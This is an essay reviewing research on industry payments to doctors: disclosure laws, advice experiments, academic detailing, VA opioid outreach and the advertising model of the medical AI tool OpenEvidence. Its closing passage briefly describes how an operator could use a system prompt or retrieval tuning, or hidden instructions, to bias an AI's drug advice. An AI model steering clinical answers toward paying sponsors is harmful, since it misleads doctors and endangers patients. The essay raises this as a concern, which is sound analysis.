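For *Effect of the public disclosure of industry payments information on patients*, Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) surveyed 2,180 American adults around the first release of the data and again two years later. By then 13% knew the information was public, and only 3% knew whether their own doctor had received anything. They cite an earlier survey in which 1.5% had used the database. Yet about 65% of patients were seeing a doctor who had accepted a payment in the previous year.

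Massachusetts, Minnesota and Vermont already had disclosure laws, so the researchers used their residents as a comparison group. The national release made no detectable difference to what people knew about their own doctors. Awareness that the data existed rose by 9.6 percentage points relative to the comparison group, mostly because it fell in those three states. In the rest of the country it rose by only about three points.

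Disclosure may also have made patients slightly more suspicious of doctors in general. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* (2019), by the same team, followed 1,388 people who had kept the same doctor. Their trust in that doctor averaged 20.5 on a scale from 5 to 25, and it fell by 0.56 points relative to the comparison states. The fall was small, and only 144 people in the study lived in the comparison states. Trust fell whether or not patients knew about any payments to their doctor. If patients lose trust in paid and unpaid doctors alike, a doctor gains no trust by refusing payments.

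### Prescribing in Massachusetts

Doctors might change their behaviour even if patients never look at the disclosures. The best evidence comes from Massachusetts, whose disclosure law took effect in July 2009. *Let the Sunshine In* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2020) uses insurance claims to compare doctors in counties along the state's border with doctors just across it, in states without such a law. In the results for 2006 to 2011, the Massachusetts doctors' prescriptions fell relative to their neighbours' by 46% to 54% for branded statins, 50% to 56% for branded antidepressants and 31% to 32% for branded antipsychotics (Medical Xpress, *The impact of disclosure laws on prescription patterns*, 2020).

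These falls are too large for lost payments to explain. Carey, Lieber and Miller found that payments raised the number of patients on a promoted drug by only about 2%, so ending them should not halve prescriptions. Generic prescriptions also fell, though by less, even though generic manufacturers rarely pay doctors. Guo and colleagues suggest that doctors began to watch their own behaviour and prescribed less freely overall. Another possibility is that something else changed on the Massachusetts side of the border.

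A larger study, *Regulating Conflicts of Interest in Medicine Through Public Disclosure* (Chao and Larkin, 2022), also found an effect. It examined prescriptions for 262 drugs by 5,730 doctors in five states. Massachusetts doctors prescribed fewer branded drugs after the law, and the fall was greater among doctors who had prescribed many of them before and for drugs with large sales forces. UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts*, which describes a smaller sample from the same research, puts the fall at about 4%, which is much easier to reconcile with the known effect of payments.

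Prescribing began to fall before the state had released any data, so patients' reactions to the data cannot have caused the fall. Chao and Larkin think some doctors changed their behaviour to avoid appearing biased. But *From symbolism to substance* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2025) reports that the Massachusetts disclosure law also banned gifts and made companies adopt a code of conduct, train their staff and audit their own compliance. Any of these measures could have reduced prescribing, even if doctors were not worried about appearing biased.

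Other states' laws suggest that disclosure alone does less. Cheng and colleagues cite a study that found negligible effects on branded prescribing in Maine and West Virginia, which published only statewide totals without naming doctors. Those states are a weak test of disclosure by name, because a doctor has little reason to be embarrassed by a total. Cheng and colleagues also cite research by King and Bearman, which found that gift bans slowed the uptake of new drugs more than disclosure did. *Doctors' Conflict-of-Interest; What it Looks Like and What to do About it* reports that this research covered 189 million psychiatric prescriptions.

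### Whether companies paid less

The federal law makes public the names of doctors who receive payments but doesn't ban any payments, so it is a better test of disclosure alone. Researchers know more about its effect on payments than on prescribing, because most studies of prescribing under the law lack data from before it began.

*Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act* (Cheng, Duan and Zhou, 2024) used earlier payment records from four large companies that had published them under legal settlements. It compared Massachusetts and Minnesota, which already had disclosure laws, with neighbouring states. After the federal law began, the number of doctors receiving meals fell by nearly 900 a year in the average neighbouring state, relative to the state with the older law. Travel payments showed no clear change in the main analysis. Each comparison used only 16 annual figures,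 so a few unusual years could have affected the result.

In their 2025 study, Cheng and colleagues matched Massachusetts with Maryland instead and found that travel payments fell 44% more in Maryland after the federal law. They infer that Massachusetts's own law had already reduced such payments. They found no significant difference for meals, or for either type of payment in the three other states they examined. The contrast with their earlier results shows how much these estimates depend on which states researchers compare.

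*The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians* (Guo, Sriram and Manchanda, 2021) examined $100 million in payments to 50,000 doctors for 16 diabetes brands. Putting the data online did not significantly change the average monthly payment, though payments may have risen for expensive drugs and for doctors who prescribed the most. Companies can also use the database, for instance to see which doctors their competitors pay. But doctors knew about the disclosure law before the data went online, so the study would miss those who had already stopped accepting payments.

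The national figures show no lasting decline. The table combines data from CMS's *Annual Report on the Open Payments Program* (2026) with PALTmed's figures for 2025.

| Year | General payments | Research payments | Physicians with a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $3.12 billion | $6.30 billion | 632,812 |
| 2019 | $3.72 billion | $6.64 billion | 626,323 |
| 2020 | $2.19 billion | $7.05 billion | 494,074 |
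| 2021 | $3.27 billion | $7.82 billion | 539,879 |
| 2022 | $3.84 billion | $8.11 billion | 596,676 |
| 2023 | $3.32 billion | $8.43 billion | 633,205 |
| 2024 | $3.33 billion | $8.52 billion | 651,977 |
| 2025 | $3.92 billion | $9.50 billion | 667,898 |

General payments, such as fees and meals, dropped during the pandemic and then recovered. They were about 26% higher in 2025 than in 2018, roughly in line with inflation, although the later totals also include payments to nurses and physician assistants. Payments might have grown faster without the law, but publication evidently didn't embarrass most doctors enough to stop them from accepting payments.

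### An experiment with jars of coins

Disclosure could also work if the doctor told the patient directly. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested the effect of revealing an advisor's conflict of interest to the person being advised. Cain's dissertation of the same title describes the procedure in full.

The researchers recruited 147 students and assigned each to be an estimator or an advisor. Estimators guessed the value of six jars of coins, which held between $10.01 and $27.06. They saw each jar for about ten seconds from about three feet away. Advisors could examine the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. For each jar, an advisor wrote down a suggested value, and the experimenter passed it to an estimator, who then guessed.

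Estimators earned up to $5 for an accurate guess and nothing if they were wrong by more than $5. One group of advisors was paid the same way. The other advisors had a conflict of interest because they earned more the further the guess exceeded the true value, up to $5.50. In half the sessions with a conflict, a note in large bold type under the advice disclosed how the advisor was paid.

| Average | No conflict | Conflict not disclosed | Conflict disclosed |
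|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advice given | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Advisor's pay per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisors with an undisclosed conflict suggested values a little over $3 above their own private estimates. When a note disclosed the conflict, they exaggerated by about $7. Estimators who saw the note discounted the advice more, guessing an average of $6.02 below it, compared with $3.35 without the note. But the advice rose by $4.00 and the discount grew by only $2.67, so the note led estimators to guess higher and make larger errors.

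The evidence for larger errors is strong, but the fall in estimators' pay narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. People tended to underestimate the value of the jars, which actually averaged $18.16, so inflated advice sometimes brought them closer to the truth. An undisclosed conflict therefore cost estimators almost nothing. Even with disclosure, their average guess was nearly perfect, but individual guesses were further off.

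*When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) reported further studies. In one, also described in Cain's dissertation, 261 people estimated the sale prices of houses in Pittsburgh, a task at which they were better. The houses had sold for $175,000 to $200,384. Advisors suggested about $204,000 on average when they had no conflict of interest, $236,137 when they had an undisclosed one and $255,394 when they had to disclose it in their own handwriting. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly, and doing so made them more accurate. They still earned less with disclosure than without it, because the advice was so much worse.

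### Why the warning backfired

Cain and colleagues propose that disclosure gives advisors a moral licence. An advisor who would normally feel guilty about misleading someone may feel that a warned listener is responsible for the outcome. In one of the 2011 studies, people judged biased advice less unethical when it followed a disclosure. Advisors may also exaggerate to offset the discount they expect listeners to apply. The evidence for this is more mixed, since some advisors toned down their advice, fearing that listeners would dismiss it.

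Listeners discount biased advice too little. People's estimates tend to move towards a number they have just heard, even if they know it is unreliable. Cain's dissertation describes a test in which 112 students estimated quantities such as the US population after seeing a figure 50% too high or too low. Some also read a warning that the figure came from a person trying to push their answers up or down. The figures strongly affected the answers, and the warnings made no detectable difference.

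Even a listener who resists that pull has to guess how large the bias is. A patient who learns that a doctor has received $2,000 from a drug's maker doesn't know whether the doctor would have recommended the drug anyway.

Disclosure can also make bad advice harder to refuse. *The Limits of Transparency* (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011) describes an experiment in which people chose between two dice with different prizes. Die A was worth more than twice as much on average, but some advisors would win something only if the person they advised chose die B. Among people whose advisor recommended B, 52% chose it when they did not know about the conflict of interest, and 81% chose it when the advisor disclosed the conflict. Disclosure made people trust the advice less but feel more pressure to follow it, partly because refusing would imply that the advisor was corrupt. Patients could easily feel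 the same pressure with their doctors.

### When disclosure helped

Small changes to the dice experiment reduced this pressure. People were less likely to follow the bad advice if they learned of the conflict privately from someone other than the advisor, if they made their choice out of the advisor's sight, or if they had time to think first.

In another of the experiments, a second opinion helped, but only under conditions that patients can rarely arrange. Both advisors had to give their advice at the same time, the listener had to know which one had a conflict of interest, and that advisor's bias had to be obvious.

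In other experiments, disclosure improved the advice itself. *The Disclosure Penalty and the Altruistic Signal* (Sah and Feiler, 2020) cites three, including Sah (2019). The other two suggest that disclosure works better when listeners can punish biased advisors (Church and Kuang) or get many rounds of feedback on the advice (Koch and Schmidt). Deck and Tracy used coin jars again in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*. They argue that disclosure may be unnecessary when advisors compete for clients, and can still make matters worse.

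Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, object that the experiments favourable to disclosure often make it unrealistically clear that the advisor is lying. The objection is strong in medicine, because patients can rarely tell that a prescription was biased, so the doctor is unlikely to receive feedback or punishment. The unfavourable experiments also differ from medicine in an important way, because their advisors knew they were exaggerating. A doctor influenced by a free lunch may sincerely believe the advice, and would then feel no guilt that disclosure could relieve.

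### Disclosure to auditors

Open Payments avoids the awkwardness of the dice experiment because patients can look up their doctor at home, but hardly any of them do. It has been much more useful to researchers, who can look for patterns across thousands of doctors, as Carey, Lieber and Miller did, rather than decide how far to trust one doctor's recommendation. Without such records, companies could more easily claim that small gifts made no difference.

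An auditor still needs complete records, and Open Payments has large gaps. It leaves out free samples and sales visits that involve no reportable payment. It would not have shown Purdue's payments to Practice Fusion, a software company, because it covers only payments to clinicians and teaching hospitals.

CMS does little to check what companies report. In the year to September 2025 it completed four audits, sent nine warning letters and imposed no fines. Its compliance efforts led to changes in 2,170 records, while companies reported more than 16 million records for 2024 alone.

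Prosecutors could use the database to look for doctors whose fees rose along with their prescriptions. But most payments are legal, and a kickback case also requires evidence of intent, which the database does not contain. A hospital could act without such evidence, for example by keeping doctors with large speaking fees off the committee that chooses its drugs.

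## Academic detailing by visitors with nothing to sell

Academic detailing tries to give doctors better advice, while disclosure only warns people that advice may be biased. Universities and health systems send trained visitors, usually pharmacists, who discuss drugs with doctors and have no product to sell. Jerry Avorn and Stephen Soumerai of Harvard Medical School ran one of the first trials of it. Shortly before they published the trial, Avorn had also studied where doctors' beliefs about drugs came from.

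### Drugs on which advertisements and research disagreed

In 1982 Avorn, Chen and Hartley surveyed a random sample of primary care doctors in the Boston area. The doctors said they relied on scientific sources and that advertisements and sales representatives had little influence on them. Claims like this are usually hard to check because advertisements and journals agree about much of what a drug does. A doctor who believes that penicillin cures a throat infection could have learned it from either.

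The researchers therefore asked about two groups of drugs on which advertisements and medical journals disagreed. Advertisements presented propoxyphene, a prescription painkiller, as highly effective. But according to *Propoxyphene* (1977), a review of the research, it was doubtful that a standard dose relieved pain as well as 650 milligrams of aspirin, about two tablets. Companies also promoted cerebral vasodilators, drugs meant to widen blood vessels in the brain, for confusion in old age, though research did not support this use. Doctors who believed in these drugs were agreeing with the advertisements rather than the journals.

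*Efficacy and Cost-Containment in Hospital Pharmacotherapy* (Soumerai and Avorn, 1984) notes that doctors' beliefs matched the commercial message even when the doctors denied that it had much influence on them.

The match does not prove that each doctor got the belief from a company, since some may have heard it from a colleague or seen patients improve for other reasons. Soumerai (2005) lists several other causes of poor prescribing, including too much trust in clinical experience and the wish to offer something for conditions, such as dementia, that have no good treatment. But the survey shows that doctors misjudged how closely their views followed the research.

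Eli Lilly's campaign to warn doctors about propoxyphene had no detectable effect on the drug's use. It also shows why companies are unlikely to correct such beliefs themselves. According to a 1978 government appraisal quoted by Public Citizen, a consumer group that had petitioned for a ban, in most visits the sales representatives did not emphasise the warnings, and in 50% to 75% of visits they left free samples of the drug.

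### The 1983 trial

If sales visits could spread mistaken beliefs, similar visits might correct them. In *Improving Drug-Therapy Decisions through Educational Outreach*, Avorn and Soumerai (1983) tested this in four states. They used Medicaid records to find doctors who prescribed moderate or large amounts of the drugs the visits were meant to discourage. These were propoxyphene, vasodilators and cephalexin, an antibiotic that doctors often chose when a cheaper one would have worked. *Strategies To Increase Alcohol Screening in Health Care Settings* puts the number of doctors at 435.

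The researchers randomly assigned the doctors to three groups. One received visits from a pharmacist along with printed material, another received only the printed material, and a control group received neither. Doctors who were offered visits cut their prescribing of the targeted drugs by 14% compared with the control group. The printed material alone had no effect, according to *Opioid Academic Detailing* (Adams, 2025).

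Random assignment removes the selection problem that weakens most studies of sales visits. Doctors were also willing to take part. Adams reports that 90% of those assigned two visits completed at least one, and 80% completed both.

Doctors who had a second visit changed their prescribing twice as much as those who had only one. This difference may overstate the effect of the second visit, because doctors who made time for it may have been more open to the advice from the start.

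### What the visitors did

In *Principles of Educational Outreach ('Academic Detailing') to Improve Clinical Decision Making*, Soumerai and Avorn (1990) explain how they adapted the sales visit. They based their recommended techniques on interviews with former sales representatives, videotapes of them at work, and research on persuasion and adult learning.

- Find out why doctors prescribe the drug. Some know that it works poorly but prescribe it because patients ask for it, so more evidence about its weakness won't change their minds.
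- Start with doctors who prescribe the drug most. They have the most prescriptions to change, so each visit can achieve more.
- Involve respected local doctors, because their colleagues tend to copy them.
- Make clear that the visit comes from a neutral body, such as a medical school. Doctors know that a company's representative has a reason to exaggerate.
- Present both sides of a dispute. Doctors who already know the opposing argument will distrust a visitor who ignores it.
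- Ask questions. The answers show the visitor which points matter to this doctor, and people learn more when they take part.
- Repeat a few main points and illustrate them in a short leaflet, because doctors will remember little else.
- Suggest something to do instead. People give up a habit more easily when they have a replacement for it.
- Return to discuss any difficulties and praise improvements.

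For example, the visitors gave doctors a leaflet they could use to "prescribe" a walking programme instead of a vasodilator for patients with poor circulation in their legs. Doctors at a teaching hospital believed a marketing claim that the antibiotic tobramycin was safer for the kidneys than the alternative, gentamicin. The researchers raised the dispute themselves and supplied studies that had found no meaningful difference.

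They also considered giving doctors a sample pack labelled as the best antibiotic treatment for viral infections of the nose and throat, but never used it. Every compartment would have been empty, since antibiotics do not work against viruses.

The pharmacists needed only about two days of formal training after studying a manual. They watched videotapes in which a former sales representative tried to persuade Avorn, who played a hostile doctor, an indifferent one and a receptive one. Then they practised on each other and on real doctors outside the trial.

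Soumerai and Avorn wanted to leave out anything manipulative and criticised some of the incentives companies used. One manufacturer had offered doctors points towards free flights for each patient they put on its heart drug. The trial tested the remaining techniques together, so it cannot show which of them changed prescribing.

### How large the effect usually is

Later trials found smaller effects than the 14% might suggest, though they often measured them differently. *Educational outreach visits* (O'Brien, Rogers and colleagues, 2007), a Cochrane review, covered 69 randomised trials with more than 15,000 health professionals. Its main measure was the percentage-point change in how often professionals followed the visitor's recommendation, minus the change in a group that received no visits. If doctors chose the recommended drug for 50% of patients before the visits and 57% afterwards,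 while the control group went from 50% to 52%, the effect would be 5 points.

The median effect was 5.6 points across all kinds of practice and 4.8 points for prescribing. The middle half of the prescribing results ranged from 3.0 to 6.5 points, which is unusually consistent for trials of different drugs in different places. For other kinds of practice, such as screening, the middle half ranged from 3.6 to 16.0 points, and the researchers could not explain why the effects varied so much.

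In *Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing*, Rome, Dancel and colleagues (2025) updated the evidence with 118 studies published between 2007 and 2022. In the 36 studies they judged most reliable, the median change was 4.0 points, close to the earlier figure, but the middle half of the results ranged from 0.3 to 11.3 points. Detailing improved every prescribing outcome measured in eighteen of these studies, some outcomes in seven, and none in eleven.

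Some of the success may be due to other measures, because most of the 36 studies combined the visits with something else, such as reports on each doctor's prescribing or computer alerts. Those combinations improved 26 of 38 outcomes, while visits alone improved 10 of 29. The table shows how much results differed between individual trials in the review.

| Trial | Aim of the visits | Compared with | Result |
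|---|---|---|---|
| 235 providers, Nepal, 2013 | Better treatment of childhood diarrhoea | Usual care | Adherence to guidelines rose 48.5 points |
| 14 practices, US, 2009 | Fewer heavily marketed sleeping pills | Usual care, or computer alerts alone | With alerts, 26% below usual care but similar to alerts alone |
| 72 practices, UK, 2007 | More cost-effective antidepressants | Mailed guidelines | No difference |
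| 98 clinics, Ireland, 2009 | Fewer antibiotics | Mailed report on the doctor's prescribing | No significant difference |
| 38 clinics, Portugal, 2018 | Changes in painkillers and stomach drugs | Usual care | No significant difference |
| 40 nursing homes, Canada, 2020 | Fewer daily antipsychotics | Usual care | No significant change |

The American trial is especially relevant to commercial promotion because the visits targeted drugs that companies were marketing heavily. An alert alone worked about as well as an alert plus a visit. The Irish trial is harder to interpret because visits did no better than a mailed report, which could mean that both worked or that neither did.

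People who evaluate academic detailing can also have an interest in the result. Avorn helped write Rome and colleagues' review, as did some people who worked for Alosa Health, which provides such visits. The group did not register the review in advance, but they reported the unsuccessful trials in detail, so readers can see how often the method failed.

### Whether small changes are worth paying for

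A change of four or five percentage points can be worthwhile if it affects many patients. Suppose a programme costs $500 per doctor and moves 4.8% of the relevant patients to a cheaper drug that works equally well. With 100 such patients per doctor, the programme costs about $104 for each patient who switches. If the cheaper drug saves $20 a month per patient, the programme pays for itself in a little over five months. With only ten such patients per doctor, it costs over $1,000 per switch and takes more than four years to pay for itself.

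These figures are invented, but they illustrate a point made in *When Is It Cost-effective to Change the Behavior of Health Professionals?* Even if a treatment is good value, a campaign to promote it may not be, because persuading doctors adds to the cost.

In a later analysis of the 1983 trial, the same researchers estimated that a full-scale programme would save two to three times what it cost, without counting any improvement in patients' care. Moderate and heavy prescribers reduced their use of the targeted drugs by similar proportions, so visits to the heaviest prescribers saved the most money. Drug companies start with heavy prescribers for much the same reason.

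### Opioids in the Veterans Affairs system

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care to military veterans, runs the largest programme focused on opioids. In 2015 it began sending pharmacists to its primary care teams across the country, for visits that typically lasted about 40 minutes. The pharmacists encouraged doctors to prescribe fewer and weaker opioids, check patients' prescription histories, treat addiction and supply naloxone, a drug that reverses overdoses.

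*Can Educational Outreach Improve Experts' Decision Making?* (Zhang 2024) used difference-in-differences to compare 3,397 teams visited by the end of 2019 with 3,019 that were not, which together cared for about five million patients. Zhang assigned each patient to the team they had in October 2014, before the programme began, so a team could not appear to improve just because its heaviest opioid users had left.

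The table shows the average effect over the two years after a team's first visit. Except for pain, the figures are per 1,000 patients every three months.

| Outcome | Before | Effect of the visits |
|---|---|---|
| Naloxone prescriptions | 0.45 | +0.92 (about 200%) |
| Opioid prescriptions | 269 | −16.6 (6%) |
| Checks of prescription histories | 19.2 | +1.8 (9%) |
| Emergency or hospital visits for overdoses, suicide attempts and accidents | 4.8 | −0.10 (2%) |
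| Deaths from any cause | 7.36 | −0.08 (1%), not significant |
| Average pain score, 0 to 10 | 2.5 | No detectable change |

The fall in opioid prescriptions is roughly half the rise that Staiger and colleagues found when Purdue's representatives frequently visited doctors in Massachusetts, though that study counted only Purdue's drugs. The largest cuts in the VA were in high doses, which are the most dangerous. Patients on average reported no more pain than before, which suggests many of the prescriptions had done little good.

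The VA gave priority to teams with many opioid patients instead of choosing teams at random, and those teams' prescribing might have fallen anyway as the country became more cautious. But prescribing in the two groups had moved in parallel before the visits, and the results were similar when Zhang compared teams within the same facility. Zhang also had a post in the VA's mental health office, so the evaluation was not entirely external.

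The evidence that patients benefited is weaker than the evidence that prescribing changed. The 2% fall in emergency and hospital visits was significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than the usual 5%. Zhang's estimate that each additional team brought a net benefit of $15,306 over two years depends mainly on that fall and leaves out the fixed costs of running the programme. The detailing visits had no clear effect on overdose deaths.

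In May 2026 Zhang and three colleagues published an editorial on opioid use disorder, *Academic detailing is effective at altering clinician practice and patient outcomes*. The 2024 estimates for treatment of that disorder were imprecise. Prescriptions for drugs such as buprenorphine, which reduce cravings and withdrawal, rose by about 18%, but the increase could have been due to chance.

Randomised trials of opioid prescribing have been much smaller. Rome and colleagues describe one with 53 primary care doctors in Boston. Some received a visit from an opioid expert and help from a nurse, and the others had only an electronic patient registry. Adherence to prescribing guidelines rose by 29 points among the visited doctors compared with the others, but early refills did not change. In a Melbourne hospital, pharmacists gave some surgical units one half-hour session. The share of patients who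 went home with slow-release opioids fell by 15% in those units and 6.4% in the others.

*Improved opioid prescribing in primary care* (Krüger, Franck and colleagues, 2025) sets out the plan for a Swedish trial that will test a combination of measures. *Brief Prescribing Support and Buprenorphine Adoption in Rural Primary Care*, a 2026 pilot trial in Ohio, compared giving doctors support in prescribing buprenorphine with giving them copies of the guidelines. It randomised only six health systems, so a difference between the groups could easily reflect how those systems already worked.

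### How long the effect lasts

In the VA, the drop in opioid prescribing grew from about 5 prescriptions per 1,000 patients in the first three months to 30 after two years, and it lasted at least three years. By contrast, Carey, Lieber and Miller found that the effect of a company's meals disappeared within a year. But VA teams kept receiving short follow-up visits, so the VA results don't show how long the effect of a single visit would last.

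Other studies have had mixed results. In Australian nursing homes, a training programme for staff reduced the share of residents taking benzodiazepines, a type of sedative, by 7.5 percentage points after six months, and most of that reduction remained after 18 months. It also reduced the use of antipsychotics by 4.6 percentage points, but that reduction did not last. Pinto, Heleno and colleagues (2018), in *Effectiveness of educational outreach visits compared with usual guideline dissemination*, ran their Portuguese trial for 18 months because the long-term effects were uncertain, but found no significant effect.

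### Who pays for the visits

Drug companies can send many more visitors than academic detailing programs can. In the early 1980s they already had about 28,000 representatives in the United States, roughly one for every ten doctors in office practice, and spent at least $5,000 per doctor each year on sales visits. The VA had a government order and a national staff, but after four years it had reached only about half of its primary care teams. Outside the VA, Alosa Health reports that it provided materials on 16 clinical topics across more than 45 states in 2025. Those figures show a wide reach but don't measure how many doctors changed their prescribing.

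Incentives partly explain the gap. A successful sales visit earns the company the money to pay for the next one, but when an independent visit leads doctors to prescribe less, the savings go to patients and insurers, and the organisation that sent the visitor may receive nothing. This problem is smaller in a system like the VA, which pays for both the visits and the drugs. Rome and colleagues note that such integrated systems have adopted academic detailing most intensively.

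Gudrais, in *"Unsales" Pitches*, quotes Avorn as saying that independent visitors can tell doctors they are not trying to sell them anything. This advantage over sales representatives may have helped persuade 92% of the doctors assigned to visits in the 1983 trial to meet the pharmacist.

### Who decides what the visitor says

A visitor with nothing to sell can still be biased. Soumerai and Avorn acknowledge that a drug company has a simple goal, while a health plan has two that can conflict, good care and low costs. An insurer that pays for the visits might emphasise cheap drugs even when an expensive one is better for some patients.

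Independent educators also select their arguments. Soumerai and Avorn reproduce a hospital leaflet meant to change how doctors used an antibiotic. The hospital wanted to save money, but the leaflet emphasised how the body processes the drug more than what it costs, presumably because doctors would find that more persuasive. The argument may still have been sound.

The larger danger is that the independent advice is wrong and that effective persuasion then spreads the error faster. In the late 1990s, a visitor who followed the pain societies' joint statement would have encouraged doctors to prescribe opioids for chronic pain. A visitor who relied on journal articles would have overstated how well antidepressants worked.

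Even good advice can harm some patients if doctors apply it too rigidly. Researchers have linked sudden cuts in opioid doses to suicide and mental health crises. Zhang found no increase in these harms when VA doctors reduced prescribing gradually, but an average across millions of patients could hide harm to a few. Programmes can reduce these risks by publishing their materials, naming who pays for them and letting outside experts challenge the recommendations before the visits begin.

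## OpenEvidence and advertising in medical AI

Independent advice for doctors is hard to fund, which is one reason academic detailing has stayed small. OpenEvidence, an American company that Daniel Nadler founded in 2022, offers doctors a free AI advisor and gets most of its income from advertisers, chiefly drug and medical device companies. The advisor answers doctors' clinical questions from the medical literature and cites the studies it used.

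### How many doctors use it

Gizmodo's *Your Doctor Is Most Likely Consulting This Free AI Chatbot, Report Says* cites a spring 2026 NBC News report that about 65% of US doctors used OpenEvidence, across almost 27 million patient encounters in April. Boing Boing's *Two-thirds of US doctors now ask an AI chatbot for treatment advice* (2026) puts the number of doctors at about 650,000 and notes that the figures came from OpenEvidence.

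A study published in *JAMA* in October covered 950,000 American physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. The number using OpenEvidence each month grew from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026. Over that period they sent it 270 million queries, of which 51.9% concerned clinical decisions, particularly about treatment.

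Clinicians often asked about fields outside their own specialty. A free tool is especially useful there, but a doctor who doesn't know a field well is also less likely to notice that an answer has left out a cheaper drug. Most of the doctors NBC interviewed said they opened the cited sources only when an answer surprised them. An answer that favoured one of several reasonable drugs would probably not surprise them.

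In December 2026, OpenEvidence also began offering hospitals across the US free integration with the software where doctors keep patients' records (Hughes, 2026, *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals*). The connected version can use details from a patient's record, such as several years of blood pressure readings. At Cedars-Sinai, one of the hospitals that helped design it, more than 60% of queries drew on the record six months after launch (Pennic, 2026, *OpenEvidence Expands Enterprise Deployment and EHR Integration to Every U.S. Health System*). Pennic does not make clear whether doctors will see advertisements inside the hospital version, as doctors saw Practice Fusion's paid pain alert inside free record software.

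### What advertisers pay

OpenEvidence was taking in about $300 million a year in July 2026, twice as much as seven months earlier, and roughly breaking even, according to an unnamed source quoted by The Information and repeated in PYMNTS's *Medical AI Startup OpenEvidence Weighs $200 Million Funding Round* (2026). *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* (Stenlund, 2026) reports, drawing on the *Financial Times*, that advertising was expected to bring in $400 million to $500 million in 2026. In September investors valued the company at $15 billion.

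All the advertisers together were paying about $430 a year for each clinician, which is $300 million divided by the 703,265 monthly users. Carey, Lieber and Miller estimated that a single drug company spent $596 a year per doctor on visits and meals.

The same $430 is roughly what a subscription would have to cost to replace the advertising if nobody stopped using the tool. Many would stop, so the price would have to be higher. This is the best argument for the advertisements. OpenEvidence states in its advertising policy that advertising allows it to serve all health professionals free and equally, whether they work in large, wealthy institutions or small practices. Without the tool, a rural doctor who has no hospital library might have to rely on material left by sales representatives.

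Instead of relying on advertising or doctors' subscriptions, a tool could charge hospitals and insurers, which benefit when doctors choose well, but the small budgets for academic detailing suggest that many would not pay. Free access also doesn't justify every kind of advertisement, because a tool could refuse the kinds most likely to distort a decision and still be free, though it would earn less.

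Drug companies could use their money to influence doctors through OpenEvidence by advertising beside its answers, paying to change the answers, or shaping the medical literature the answers come from. The evidence for each of these is very different.

### Advertisements beside the answer

OpenEvidence sells advertisements. In its advertising policy, last updated in August 2024, the company promises to mark ads clearly and keep them separate from its answers. It makes advertisers responsible for the accuracy and objectivity of their material. It won't knowingly accept ads for products it judges "ineffective" or "dangerous".

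The policy allows banFners and videos, contextual ads that match the subject a reader is looking at, and native ads that resemble the content around them. Clicking an ad may take the doctor to a sponsored area within OpenEvidence. A doctor could therefore read an independent answer about diabetes and then a manufacturer's account of its diabetes drug without leaving the site.

OpenEvidence describes its answer system and its advertising system as "fully unconnected". This is hard to reconcile with contextual advertising if the advertisements depend on what the doctor asked, because the advertising system would then need some information about the question. The two claims are compatible if the question can affect the advertisement but the advertisement cannot affect the answer. Even then, an advertiser could reach a doctor at the moment of choosing a drug for a particular patient, which a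 sales representative can rarely do.

Medical journals have an older rule against something similar. According to EBSCO, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many journals follow, advises journals not to sell advertisements meant to appear beside articles about the same product, though they may run those advertisements elsewhere. Placing the two together might lead readers to take the article as support for the advertisement, and might tempt editors to commission articles that would attract advertisers.

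The rule does not bind OpenEvidence, which is not a journal. If it did, the company could still sell advertising, for example by choosing advertisements based on the doctor's specialty instead of the question. A cardiologist would then see the same heart drug advertised whether the question was about that drug, a competing drug or a skin rash. Advertisers would probably pay less for this, and the difference in price would be a fair measure of how much they value appearing next to a relevant answer.

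Singh and Mello discussed these advertisements in a *JAMA* Viewpoint in June 2026 and, according to EBSCO, drew attention to tools that show advertising alongside information that doctors can use to earn continuing education credits. OpenEvidence is one of these tools, since clinicians can earn credit for the questions they ask it at work. Doctors need these credits to keep their qualifications current, and critics have argued for decades that drug companies should not pay for the teaching. A doctor who earns credit by reading an answer beside a drug advertisement is in a similar position to one who attends a company-funded course, except that the advertiser doesn't choose the lesson.

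EBSCO has an interest in this argument because it sells a subscription product that competes with OpenEvidence. It also exaggerates how far medicine had already solved the problem. It describes company-funded education and journal advertising as things of the past, but Schwartz and Woloshin found that drug companies were still paying for journal advertising in 2016. The criticism may still be right, and the committee's rule exists regardless of who quotes it. The journals are not entirely detached either, since OpenEvidence has content agreements with both *JAMA* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

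There is little evidence on how the advertisements affect prescribing. Studies of sponsored meals suggest that a brief reminder of a drug can be enough to raise its use, and an advertisement is also a reminder. But a meal usually comes with a conversation and perhaps a sense of obligation, which a banner lacks. Banners cost so little to show that they could pay for themselves even with a much smaller effect on each doctor.

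OpenEvidence could measure how its advertisements affect prescribing better than anyone has measured the effect of drug company meals. It could hide a drug's advertisements from a random half of doctors and compare what the two halves prescribed. Clinicians sign up with their federal provider identification number, so matching them to prescription records should be possible. Advertisers would presumably want to see the results, and the advertising policy does not cover sharing them. Open Payments would not show what companies spend on these advertisements.

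General chatbots have also begun to carry advertising. OpenAI started testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026, on its free and cheapest paid plans. *Advertising and large language models* (Crossman, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company labels the advertisements, keeps them apart from the main answer and denies that they influence it. Google has expanded advertising within the AI summaries at the top of its search results. Patients may therefore see sponsored products beside health advice, as their doctors do.

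### Payment that changes the answer

A company could also pay to change the answer itself, as Purdue paid Practice Fusion to add opioids to a treatment menu. The operator of an AI advisor could, for example, use the system prompt to tell the model to mention a certain drug, or adjust retrieval so that studies favouring that drug come up first. Laboratory tests show that hidden instructions can alter a model's health advice.

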